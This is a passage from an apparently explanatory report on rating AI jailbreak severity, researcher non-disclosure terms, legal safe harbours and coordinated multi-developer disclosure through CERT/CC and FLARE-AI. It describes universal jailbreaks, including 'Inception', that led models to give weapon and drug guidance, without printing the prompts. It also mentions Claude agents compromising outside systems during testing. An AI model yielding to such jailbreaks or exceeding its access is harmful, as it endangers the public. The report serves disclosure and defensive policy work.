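The Amazon report would probably also be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of other models are right. The first axis of Anthropic's scale concerns the point on which Anthropic and the government had disagreed, and it reflects much the same view Anthropic took in the dispute. It is still a reasonable place to start, because if ten other tools give an attacker the same help, blocking it in one model mostly inconveniences the people who use that model for defence.

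#### Problems with adding the scores

Because the rater adds the scores, a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. A public, easy technique that gives attackers slightly better help with many small tasks could get the same total as a technique that is hard to find and works on few targets but gives experts a major new ability. Raters can adjust the second technique's rating upwards, but they can't adjust the first one's downwards.

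Because the scale counts discoverability, a jailbreak scores lower if a researcher reports it privately than if they post it online. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly it responds. Researchers who behave responsibly may therefore wait longer for a fix, which could give them an incentive to publish. A developer could avoid this by also recording what the score would be if the technique leaked.

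### Who decides what attackers already have

The whole rating depends on what attackers could do without the jailbreak, so someone has to choose which tools to use as the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, considered the same problem in general risk assessments a year before the Fable 5 dispute. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from a common approach across the industry.

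Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with scanners, public attack tools and similar resources, and its earlier outline also includes weaker AI models. But it is unclear whether the comparison should include what those models can do once jailbroken. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July an attacker could break the safeguards of either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for less than $300, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held.

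If the baseline includes everything an attacker can get from a rival's model for $300, the worst-protected model lowers the severity rating of jailbreaks in all the others. The lower ratings may accurately reflect the additional danger from any one jailbreak. But several developers with weak safeguards could each cite the others' models to rate their own jailbreaks as informational, even though the public would be safer if they all improved their safeguards.

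The baseline also changes over time. A jailbreak that reveals something unique in June may no longer do so by December if a competitor has released a stronger model. A CJS rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, and a developer may have to redo it. Base CVSS scores don't need these updates because they don't consider what an attacker could get from other tools.

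### Can developers grade themselves fairly?

The company that rates a jailbreak's severity will often also have to pay to fix it, or lose sales if it withdraws the model. Resilient Cyber argues that a severity scale run by AI developers will face the same doubts as one run by software vendors for their own products. It would prefer the scale to be run by an established security organisation such as OWASP, which already has a draft AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project.

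FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many of the companies it assesses. Adam Gleave, who leads it, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act.

Ordinary vendors also grade their own flaws, and they don't always understate the severity. Discourse, for example, rated the image-library flaw as more severe in its own product than it was rated in the CVE entry. An outsider who knows how such a flaw works can repeat the CVSS calculation and dispute the score. Doing this is harder with a jailbreak that the developer has good reason to keep secret.

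Anthropic's rule against lowering the calculated level gives some protection, but only after the developer has scored the four axes. A developer that wants a mild rating can score the capability gain as zero. An independent rater could make that much harder by running the other models on the same task, without having to publish the technique.

### Would two raters agree?

Anthropic's draft includes worked examples but reports no trial in which different people rated the same jailbreaks. Small disagreements on each axis could add up. If two raters agreed 80 per cent of the time on each of the four axes, and agreement on one axis was independent of agreement on the others, they would match on all four only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). They would agree on the final level more often, because several totals can fall in the same level.

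Disagreements about capability gain matter most. Suppose two raters both consider a jailbreak broad, easy to use and already public, but one gives it 0 for capability gain and the other gives it 1. The first stops there and rates it CJS-0. The second adds high scores from the other three axes and may end up several levels higher, although the two differed by only one point on capability gain. Sacks and Moussouris differed by more than that over the Amazon report, and they probably would not have agreed on a rating, even with a scoring sheet, unless they had first agreed on the baseline.

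A developer could test whether raters agree, with fairly little effort, by giving the same twenty or thirty old jailbreaks to raters from several companies and a government body. The results would show which axes need clearer wording.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* relies less on judgement for certain dangerous subjects. It automatically checks an answer for expected technical content and accepts the jailbreak for a bounty if the answer scores at least 70 per cent. Identical answers should get the same result, but that result can still be wrong. In Anthropic's 2024 trial, many answers contained the expected technical terms without being useful. 0DIN also rates techniques from 0 to 10, taking into account how many models they work on and how dangerous the output is.

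### From software to biology

The CJS scale covers only hacking, where a tester can often establish the baseline directly by giving several models the same code and seeing which ones find the vulnerability. Nobody can safely check a weapon recipe that way, so raters in biology have to rely on expert opinion or on comparing written answers, as with the rubrics Anthropic used in its bounties.

The capability axis would also need different wording. It gives the highest score to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly help experts, and the draft contrasts this with help useful only to novices. In biology, novices are one of the main concerns, as they were in Sharma and colleagues' argument about universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak that brought thousands of novices up to the level of an ordinary graduate might not help experts at all and still be extremely dangerous.

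Log4Shell is also a poor guide to biology because publishing a way to make a pathogen more dangerous does not lead to a patch within days. With software, defenders learn from publication what to repair, and scanners help them find it. A rater could reasonably say that a jailbreak adds little once the information is public, but the information would still be dangerous.

Some of the approach does carry over. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It considers jailbreaks minor if they unlock only requests in this safety margin. The biology margin was wide too. After an update in August, Fable 5 handed about 85 per cent fewer biology questions to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The update mainly helps people with everyday questions, such as those about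 symptoms or laboratory results. Before the update, a jailbreak that unlocked only those answers would not have justified withdrawing a model.

### Later proposals

Resilient Cyber criticised the scale in the summer for ignoring what a model can do once a customer has deployed it. The same jailbreak is much less dangerous in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems. OWASP's AIVSS, then at version 0.8, covers a wider range of problems, including poisoned training data and misbehaving agents. Resilient Cyber also warned that if every developer and regulator used a different scale, security teams would have to translate between them.

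According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system in November 2026. It grades jailbreaks on the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. Rival developers may find it easier to adopt a scale from a shared industry body than one from a competitor. But the Forum's members are AI developers, so its system does not provide the independence that Resilient Cyber wanted.

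Governments would also have to decide what each level of a common scale permits them to do. Warner wanted Congress to settle that in advance by passing a law on how the government tests and approves advanced models.

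## Confidentiality terms, publication and legal protection for researchers

Outsiders can check a developer's severity rating for a jailbreak only if someone is free to describe the jailbreak to them. Whether the researcher who found it is allowed to depends on which programme received the report and what the researcher signed beforehand.

### What researchers may say

The bounties that pay most for jailbreaks also have the strictest terms. Participants in Anthropic's biological-risk bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may say publicly that the programme exists and that Anthropic selected them, but they need permission to reveal almost anything else, including the test questions, how the classifiers work and who else took part. The restriction also covers jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed, and the published terms give no end date. Anthropic may store, share and publish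 whatever participants submit, indefinitely.

The non-disclosure agreement (NDA) for the round that OpenAI opened in April 2026 covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. The continuous programme that OpenAI (2026) announced in July also requires an NDA. Under terms like April's, a winner could not publicly disclose their success.

Both companies are more open about conventional security vulnerabilities. OpenAI asks researchers to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and promises to keep the report confidential. Once it has a fix or a good enough mitigation, it agrees a publication date with the finder. In its 2024 bounty terms, OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report. Hacktron published its full account of the route through OpenAI's help forum about seven weeks after reporting it.

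Under its security bounty rules dated May 2026, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for written confirmation before telling anyone that a vulnerability exists. Researchers can still report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations.

Anthropic has applied much the same approach to jailbreaks that get hacking help out of Claude Fable 5. It opened a HackerOne channel for them in July 2026, when it published its draft severity scale. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, but anyone can submit one without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

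| Programme | Publishing after a fix | Telling other affected developers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic biological-risk bounty | Only with Anthropic's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI biological-risk bounty, April 2026 terms | The NDA covers all findings | No clear permission |
| OpenAI security reports | On an agreed date | Not while OpenAI is working on a fix |
| Anthropic security bounty | After written confirmation | Allowed for similar vulnerabilities |
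| Anthropic cyber-jailbreak channel | On an agreed date | Allowed |

HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, last updated in July 2026, make private programmes strictly confidential by default and advise anyone who intends to publish not to join one. In public programmes, a vendor can either let reports about resolved vulnerabilities become public within 30 days if neither side objects, or require its approval for each publication. If a vendor that requires approval does not answer a publication request for 180 days, despite a reminder at least every 30 days, the researcher may publish unless the programme's policy forbids it. Anthropic's requirement for written confirmation may count as such a prohibition, so researchers could not safely rely on the 180-day rule in its programme.

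### How long the reasons for secrecy last

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. The reasons cover different things, though, and most of them expire.

Details of a jailbreak help attackers because a jailbreak can be a piece of text that anybody can copy, whereas someone who read about curl's overflow still had to write attack code. The method therefore needs to stay confidential for as long as it works, which is an argument for an embargo that eventually ends. The embargo may need to last beyond the first developer's fix, because a universal jailbreak can also work on a competitor's model. But the competitor can fix its model only if somebody tells it about the jailbreak, and a researcher who has signed a broad NDA may not be allowed to.

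Fixes also take time, though people disagree about how much. Google has argued that problems with a model's content need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the nonprofit MATS Research, and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic had a new classifier for the technique in the Amazon report less than three weeks after the government suspended Fable 5. Other jailbreaks may be much harder to stop. A longer embargo would then be reasonable, but the developer should have to justify each extension. Before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date, and many fixes took more than six months. An NDA without an end date gives an AI developer the same control over publication.

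The main argument for permanent secrecy concerns the model's output. If a jailbroken model has produced usable instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, retraining a classifier does not remove the copy on the researcher's computer. Those instructions should stay private permanently, as should any prompt that itself contains dangerous details. The test questions should probably stay private too, because they show what a developer thinks an attacker would need to know.

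None of this applies to a sentence such as "I found a universal jailbreak for this model in March, and the company took 40 days to fix it." Customers and regulators learn something about the safeguards and the company from that sentence, which gives an attacker very little information. Anthropic has itself published similar information, including how many universal jailbreaks testers found in each classifier design.

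Anthropic's terms let it refuse publication for any reason, with no deadline and no appeal. The company could answer that a researcher may misjudge which details are harmless, and that it can consent to publication case by case. This is a fair argument for reviewing a draft before publication, but it does not explain why the company should have such broad power to refuse.

Descriptions of how a classifier works fall somewhere in between. They are useful to attackers until the developer replaces the classifier with a sufficiently different one, which could take years.

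In May 2026 Anthropic loosened the confidentiality terms for its Glasswing partners, who use Claude Mythos to look for software vulnerabilities. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reported that partners could share their findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, free-software maintainers and the press, within the norms of responsible disclosure. According to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, the change allowed JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, to formally warn smaller banks about faults in software they all use. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, argued that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others".

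Those findings are mostly about other companies' software, so Anthropic risks less by letting partners discuss them than by letting people describe how they beat its own safeguards. The change still shows that an NDA can include exceptions for warning the people at risk.

### The complaint that researchers have nowhere to go

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that the current NDAs protect developers' reputations more than public safety. They would let an NDA cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also allow warnings to governments and to other developers whose models have the same weakness. These terms are close to what the reasons for secrecy justify. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to handle reports.

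They attribute the difference between Anthropic's two jailbreak programmes to outside pressure. In their view, the company opened its hacking channel because the government had just forced Fable 5 off the market and it badly needed to show that it handled such reports well. The timing supports them, but it is also sensible to treat biology more strictly, since no patch can undo the release of a weapon recipe. That justifies withholding the recipe, but not stopping a researcher from telling OpenAI that a jailbreak found in Claude also works on ChatGPT.

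The two authors also object that researchers who are rejected by a bounty, or refuse to sign, have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that yields help with weapons. This is too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* describes a public form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, and whose security bounty rules give an email address for other jailbreaks. These routes offer researchers much less than the hacking channel does, because neither comes with as clear a statement of when the finder may publish.

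The complaint fits Google better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two reporting tools that Google recommends inside its products. The thumbs-down button let them label an answer as unsafe but gave them no acknowledgement and no way to follow the report. The form for reporting unlawful content carries a warning that Google may take no action. Both tools are built for complaints about a particular answer, so neither gave them a proper place to explain a method that works on hundreds of questions.

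Their most serious example involves xAI, now SpaceXAI, whose bounty rules give a separate email address for reports about models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak. The message included screenshots of several very harmful answers, among them redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

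Other researchers have had similar trouble, so the unanswered email may not have been an accident. Fire and Rokach told several leading developers about a universal jailbreak and called the responses "underwhelming". Futurism reported that some companies did not answer and others said that jailbreaks were outside their bounty programmes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason. If a model later helps someone commit an attack, victims could try to show that the developer knew about the weakness and did nothing. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks might help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company might therefore prefer not to investigate a report or discuss it in writing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI,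 as evidence that developers are thinking about liability. OpenAI later backed away from the bill, which Anthropic had opposed from the start.

The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but it is not evidence of why xAI failed to answer an email six months earlier. A small safety team with a crowded inbox would explain the silence just as well. Silence is also a poor legal defence, because the sender keeps a copy of the message, and a jury might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that tried to act on it. Lawyers may still advise staff to say as little as possible, so fear of liability is a plausible explanation, but nobody has shown that it is the main one.

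NDAs may also deter some of the people developers most want to attract. Moussouris, whom Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, cannot see why anyone would sign one to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially without a guarantee of payment. Commenters on Hacker News complained that participants in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty had no recourse if the company rejected their work. One person with a strong interest in the subject thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". People who dislike NDAs are more likely to post about them than people who sign without objecting, so these comments don't show how many researchers stay away. Those who stay away can keep quiet, report through a weaker channel, or post the jailbreak on X, where criminals can read it before the developer has a fix.

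### What can happen to a researcher without permission

Bounty participants give up some freedom to speak in exchange for explicit permission to attack a model. Researchers outside the bounty don't face those restrictions, but they may lack permission, because developers' usage policies forbid probing models for harmful outputs and rarely make a general exception for good-faith research.

The most immediate risk is losing an account. The artist Reid Southen investigated whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney banned him three times, which cost him nearly $300, according to VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*. The first ban came within eight hours after he investigated and posted results. He said the company soon changed its terms to shift the blame for infringing images to users.

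Account bans can disrupt research even when the developer has no hostile intent. Automatic monitoring for repeated attempts to get weapon instructions will flag both a careful tester and someone planning a poisoning. If the developer suspends the tester's account, the tester can no longer repeat the experiment, count the failures or check whether a fix works.

Computer-misuse law is a less likely threat to researchers but a more frightening one. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop bringing charges under the act over good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Testing whether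 a chatbot gives worse advice to one ethnic group, for instance, can reveal a flaw but may not count as security research. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so it does not stop a company from suing.

Copyright law can restrict AI research because AI systems contain software. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, with exemptions that the government reviews every three years. One exemption protects security research. In the 2024 review, supporters of AI research asked for a new exemption to cover testing models for bias and other harmful behaviour. Senator Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged the Copyright Office to extend the security exemption to AI safety.

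The Copyright Office recommended against the new exemption in October 2024. It accepted that the research was valuable, but found that researchers were hindered mainly by companies' terms of service and control over accounts, rather than by the ban on bypassing digital locks. An exemption from copyright law could not change those terms or that control. The decision did not make jailbreaking illegal, but it left researchers without a clear exemption and pointed to companies as able to remove most of the obstacles.

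### Promises not to sue or ban

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked the major developers to make that promise for independent safety research. The legal part of the proposal would protect researchers from lawsuits, and the technical part would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers would have duties in return, such as respecting users' privacy and not disrupting the service.

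The technical part matters because a promise not to sue does little to help a researcher who can no longer log in. It is also harder to keep, since a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers could let trusted outsiders such as universities vouch for researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal. They thought the companies' existing access programmes were not enough, because the programmes had too little funding, represented too narrow a group, and let the developer choose who examined its products.

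Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) addressed the argument to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They wrote that Congress already encouraged companies to protect people who looked for security vulnerabilities, but had done nothing comparable for AI safety.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group that included software security specialists and lawyers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed additions to the safe harbour. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow common rules of engagement, so that a developer could reproduce a flaw more easily and tell a serious tester from a nuisance. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, not just security vulnerabilities. The paper also called for shared systems to send each report to everyone affected by the flaw.

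Developers' promises are narrower. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) rules out legal action against people who research vulnerabilities in good faith and within its rules, and the company's 2026 security bounty offers the same protection. Both exclude jailbreaks. The 2025 policy welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email but explicitly excludes adversarial testing of models. Someone who reports a jailbreak therefore has no clear assurance against legal action over the testing that uncovered it.

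OpenAI went further in the terms it published on Bugcrowd in 2024. Although it refused to pay for jailbreaks, it extended its safe harbour to research on model issues, provided the research followed its rules. On its current disclosure page, OpenAI welcomes hackers who act in good faith but leaves the detailed conditions to its bounty rules.

HackerOne offers standard safe harbour wording that any customer can adopt. Its older safe harbour, for conventional security research, is on by default in new programmes. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a second one for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. Adoption is optional, but a company needs HackerOne's help to switch it off. The field for this safe harbour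 is blank in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bounty rules. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's requests for comment.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* sets out what the company thinks a good promise of legal protection should include. The promise should apply automatically to all good-faith research, the vendor should not be able to withdraw it afterwards, and the vendor should not be the only judge of good faith. Anthropic's policies fall short on the last point. They protect researchers who have acted in good faith "in our sole determination", so if Anthropic wanted to sue a researcher, it would also decide whether its promise applied.

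A safe harbour can help the vendor as well. Some privacy laws require companies to report data breaches, and it isn't always clear whether a researcher's access to personal data counts as one. HackerOne argues that a clear statement authorising the research in advance may help show that the access wasn't a breach.

Even HackerOne's AI wording covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, which leaves a gap when that company builds on another's model. If the maker of an AI restaurant guide adopts the wording, a researcher can try to jailbreak the guide without fear of being sued by that company. But the developer of the underlying model has made no such promise, and could still ban the researcher or cut off the guide's access to the model.

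## Reporting a flaw that affects several AI developers at once

A jailbreak that works on one product may work on every other product built on the same model, and often on rival models too. The person who finds it may have to report it to eight developers, each with its own form, rules and way of rating severity. Smaller companies that build on those models also need to know, but the finder has no list of them.

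Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say in *FLARE-AI* that researchers repeatedly asked them where to report a flaw that involved several developers, and that the answer was usually several places. The group compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and public databases of AI incidents. The table shows six of them beside FLARE-AI, the group's own reporting form.

| Reporting system | Accepts reports about | Required fields | All fields |
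|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI bounty | Google's systems | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| CERT/CC | Any system | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Any system | 15 | 53 |
| CISA | Any system | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| FLARE-AI | Any system | 6 | 17–30 |

Someone reporting the same flaw to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC has to fill in at least 30 required fields across four forms, and much of the information overlaps. A short form isn't necessarily better, because the developer may have to write back for missing details. Developers said they need the exact version of the model, how the finder reached it (for example, through a website or inside another company's product) and the country, since laws differ. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for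 these details. Recipients also said it was critical to know whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include that question.

Many AI researchers never filled in a report form. They often did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports, and even fewer had heard of CERT/CC. Researchers who report a flaw to one developer cannot assume that the others will hear about it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, although several belong to an industry body with an agreement to share such information.

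### How CERT/CC handles an AI case

CERT/CC is part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which also has an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). CERT/CC receives reports through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform where it can work on a case with the finder and the affected vendors. Staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review reports about AI together. If a case warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the developers and with companies that have built the model into their products, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also assign a CVE identifier and publish a vulnerability note, a public page that describes the flaw and records each vendor's response.

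Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, says a person who finds a flaw typically spots it in one system and is "not looking across all the vendors" to see who else has it. A coordinator can check whether other vendors are affected.

A flaw is harder to keep secret when more companies know about it. If each of eight vendors had a 5 per cent chance of leaking the details during an embargo, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 34 per cent. The vendors also work at different speeds, so whoever sets the publication date must either wait for the slowest or publish before it has protected its users. CERT/CC's formal protocol for such cases, Vultron, tracks each participant's progress, whether an embargo is in force and what the public already knows.

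In 2024 Allen Householder and colleagues at CERT/CC published a report on what they had learned from coordinating AI cases. Longpre and colleagues cite it as a sign that the established coordinators have begun to include AI in their normal work. Their review of this and related research lists several ways in which AI fits that work badly. Because a model's answers vary, there is no clear line between a system that an attacker can exploit and one that the developer has repaired. Outsiders often cannot see when the model's version changes, and many machine learning cases have little precedent.

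### Two jailbreaks and eight services

All of these difficulties appeared in vulnerability note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, which the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published on 25 April 2025. David Kuszmar (spelled "Kuzsmar" in the note) had reported a jailbreak he called Inception, which worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's model. Jacob Liddle had reported another, which worked on all of these except Meta AI. Almost identical wording worked on each service, which CERT/CC took as evidence of a weakness common to many AI systems. It said the jailbreaks were low-severity on their own but riskier because they worked on so many products.

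| Vendor | Date notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | "Not affected" by Inception |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X, for Grok | 8 April | 17 | None |

Five companies had slightly more than CERT/CC's standard 45 days, while X had little more than two weeks. Microsoft has no entry, although the note names Copilot as an affected service.

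DeepSeek's answer is the only one on record. The company did not dispute that the jailbreak worked. It said that the "internal parameters" and hidden instructions in the finder's example were hallucinations, so no real information had leaked. It therefore considered the case a traditional jailbreak and not "an architectural-level vulnerability", but promised to keep improving its safeguards. The status "Not affected" would have misled a customer who read nothing else, because it seems to have meant that DeepSeek did not count a jailbreak as a vulnerability. OpenAI and Google largely take the same position in their bounty rules.

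The note's section on solutions is more optimistic, stating that various vendors had sent statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. But the note reproduces only DeepSeek's statement and still lists the other six vendors' status as "unknown", though some of them may have answered privately. A company that had built a product on Claude or Gemini could not learn from the note whether its model had been repaired, or whether anybody had tested the repair. It could at least learn that the jailbreaks existed, which the developer probably would not have told it.

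### A "resolved" jailbreak that still worked

Nineteen months later, on 5 December 2026, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported a researcher's complaint that Anthropic had marked Kuszmar's jailbreak, Inception, as "resolved" when it still worked, and was not answering his emails. According to the article, *Anthropic* (2026), the researcher had worked with people from CERT/CC and found seven ways to jailbreak language models. Between them, these jailbreaks had led models to produce recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine and advice on setting up a plant to enrich uranium for weapons. Two of the seven worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. A few days before the company's stock market flotation, he tried Inception on Claude again with the same prompts, and it worked.

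The Greek article attributes the complaint to a piece in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), a first-person account, argues that the weaknesses affect nearly all the major models and that companies should slow down deployment until researchers understand them better. The dates do not quite fit, because IEEE Spectrum published the account on 14 July and Anthropic listed its shares around 19 November, according to Matthews. The original July text cannot have described a test in November, so either the magazine has updated it or Kuszmar made the complaint elsewhere. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly by 5 December.

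If the retest happened as described, it shows that Claude could still fail, but not how often. A repair may cut a jailbreak's success rate without bringing it to zero. Kuszmar argues that even the most basic blocklist should have stopped prompts the company had already seen. A blocklist would catch exact copies, but an attacker can get around it by changing a few words, so a developer might reasonably focus on training the model to resist the general idea. That training should also have stopped the old prompts, but apparently it didn't.

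It is also possible that the repair worked at first. Anthropic has replaced its models several times since April 2025, and a new model does not automatically inherit every correction made to an old one. Vultron treats releasing a fix as a one-time step. That is nearly always true for curl, because corrected code stays in later versions unless somebody removes it. But a language model developer has to keep the old prompts and try them on each new release, as OpenAI says it does.

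Nobody outside the company can tell which of these explanations is right, because "resolved" can mean that a model now refuses the submitted prompts, that it resists the whole technique, or just that somebody has closed the report. The label would be much more useful with a model version, a date and the number of attempts that failed. CERT/CC could ask for those details before closing a case, and again when the developer released a new model.

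The severity of the failure depends on what information Claude provided. Recipes for petrol bombs are easy to find elsewhere, and written advice is a small part of what it takes to enrich uranium. Anthropic also concentrates its strongest classifiers on a few subjects, so a jailbreak could still work for drug recipes and fail for pathogens. The company might have given the report a low priority for these reasons, but they don't justify calling it resolved.

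Kuszmar connects his complaint to incidents in which Claude agents got into outside computer systems. The connection is weak because those incidents didn't require a jailbreak. Anthropic was running the models without their usual safeguards, and it blamed a testing environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

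### FLARE-AI

Someone in Kuszmar's position can now send one report to many organisations through FLARE-AI, a free, open-source website that researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other universities released in July 2026. Its authors include McIlvenny, her colleague Greg Strom and Mark Jaycox. Strom connected the site to VINCE, and Jaycox is one of the two Google employees who had argued against paying for jailbreaks.

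The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. If the last answer is yes, the form stops and directs the user to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Only one of the 12 systems in the survey gave any guidance on such material.

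The other two answers determine which questions appear next. Suppose a user finds a restaurant guide inventing allergy information, and nobody has fallen ill yet. The flaw is a hazard because it could hurt someone without any attacker, so the form omits the questions about malicious users. If a diner had already fallen ill, the same flaw would have led to an incident, and the form would include questions about the harm. For a jailbreak, it would include the questions about attackers.

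The form requires only six fields, but a reporter can fill in as many as 30. It takes its categories of harm from AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents, and its categories of flaw from OWASP's lists of common AI security problems. It also uses earlier answers to save the reporter work. For example, once the reporter names a product, the form offers links to the policies that the product's behaviour may have broken.

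The result is a machine-readable report. When it names a particular model, FLARE-AI suggests which developer, security teams, coordinators and databases should receive it. The user can choose among dozens of recipients, and the site sends the report through the recipients' own systems or official email addresses. The user can also download the report without sending it. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default and does not ask who the user is. Only three of the 12 older systems accept anonymous reports.

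If a user selects CERT/CC, the report goes into VINCE, where CERT/CC and AISIRT review it as an ordinary case. This matters most for companies that build on other developers' models. FLARE-AI has the addresses of the large developers, but a coordinator has to work out which smaller products share the weakness.

#### Tests and early use

Between June and August 2025 the designers consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including nine from AI developers, 14 academic researchers, four from coordinators such as CERT/CC and three from bounty platforms. Finders wanted a form that was quick to complete, while recipients wanted more detail, so the form has a short compulsory part and a long optional one.

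Some of the security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found before. They ran into ambiguous terms, questions that didn't allow "unknown" as an answer, and nowhere to explain the files they had attached. The designers corrected these problems. Tests like this are good at finding what irritates users, but they cannot show whether people will report more flaws or whether developers will fix them sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to later research. The people they consulted were also mainly from North America and Europe.

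Neither the paper nor Carnegie Mellon's announcement gives the number of reports sent or flaws repaired. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems. In August, Rich Barton-Cooper and Gleave said the project was at an early stage and depended on developers choosing to take part.

FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, but its recipients still limit what they accept. A jailbreak sent through the site to Google's bounty, for example, is still out of scope. A non-disclosure agreement from one of the bounties may also stop a researcher from using the site at all. FLARE-AI saves people time and helps them find the right address, which was a large part of the problem. It would have made Kuszmar's original report easier to send, but it could not have ensured a reply from Anthropic, which did not answer his emails.

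### The proposal for a permanent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks all year from outside researchers and ordinary users, after checking their identities. Its staff would grade each jailbreak against a single standard, written with help from the developers, and would ask outside specialists whether the model's answers were really dangerous. The clearinghouse would then tell all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. After the embargo, finders could publish under their own names and collect a bounty funded by the developers.

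It would also publish how many jailbreak reports it had received for each model, how serious the jailbreaks were, and how long the developer took to fix them. Outsiders have nothing like this now. A hospital choosing between two models could use these figures to see which developer fixed its safeguards faster.

Several other organisations, including the Frontier Model Forum and SecureBio, have made overlapping proposals. Carnegie Mellon adds that recent federal initiatives have called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, though a clearinghouse built around security vulnerabilities might not accept reports of a jailbreak that produces instructions for making a weapon.

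#### A store of working jailbreaks

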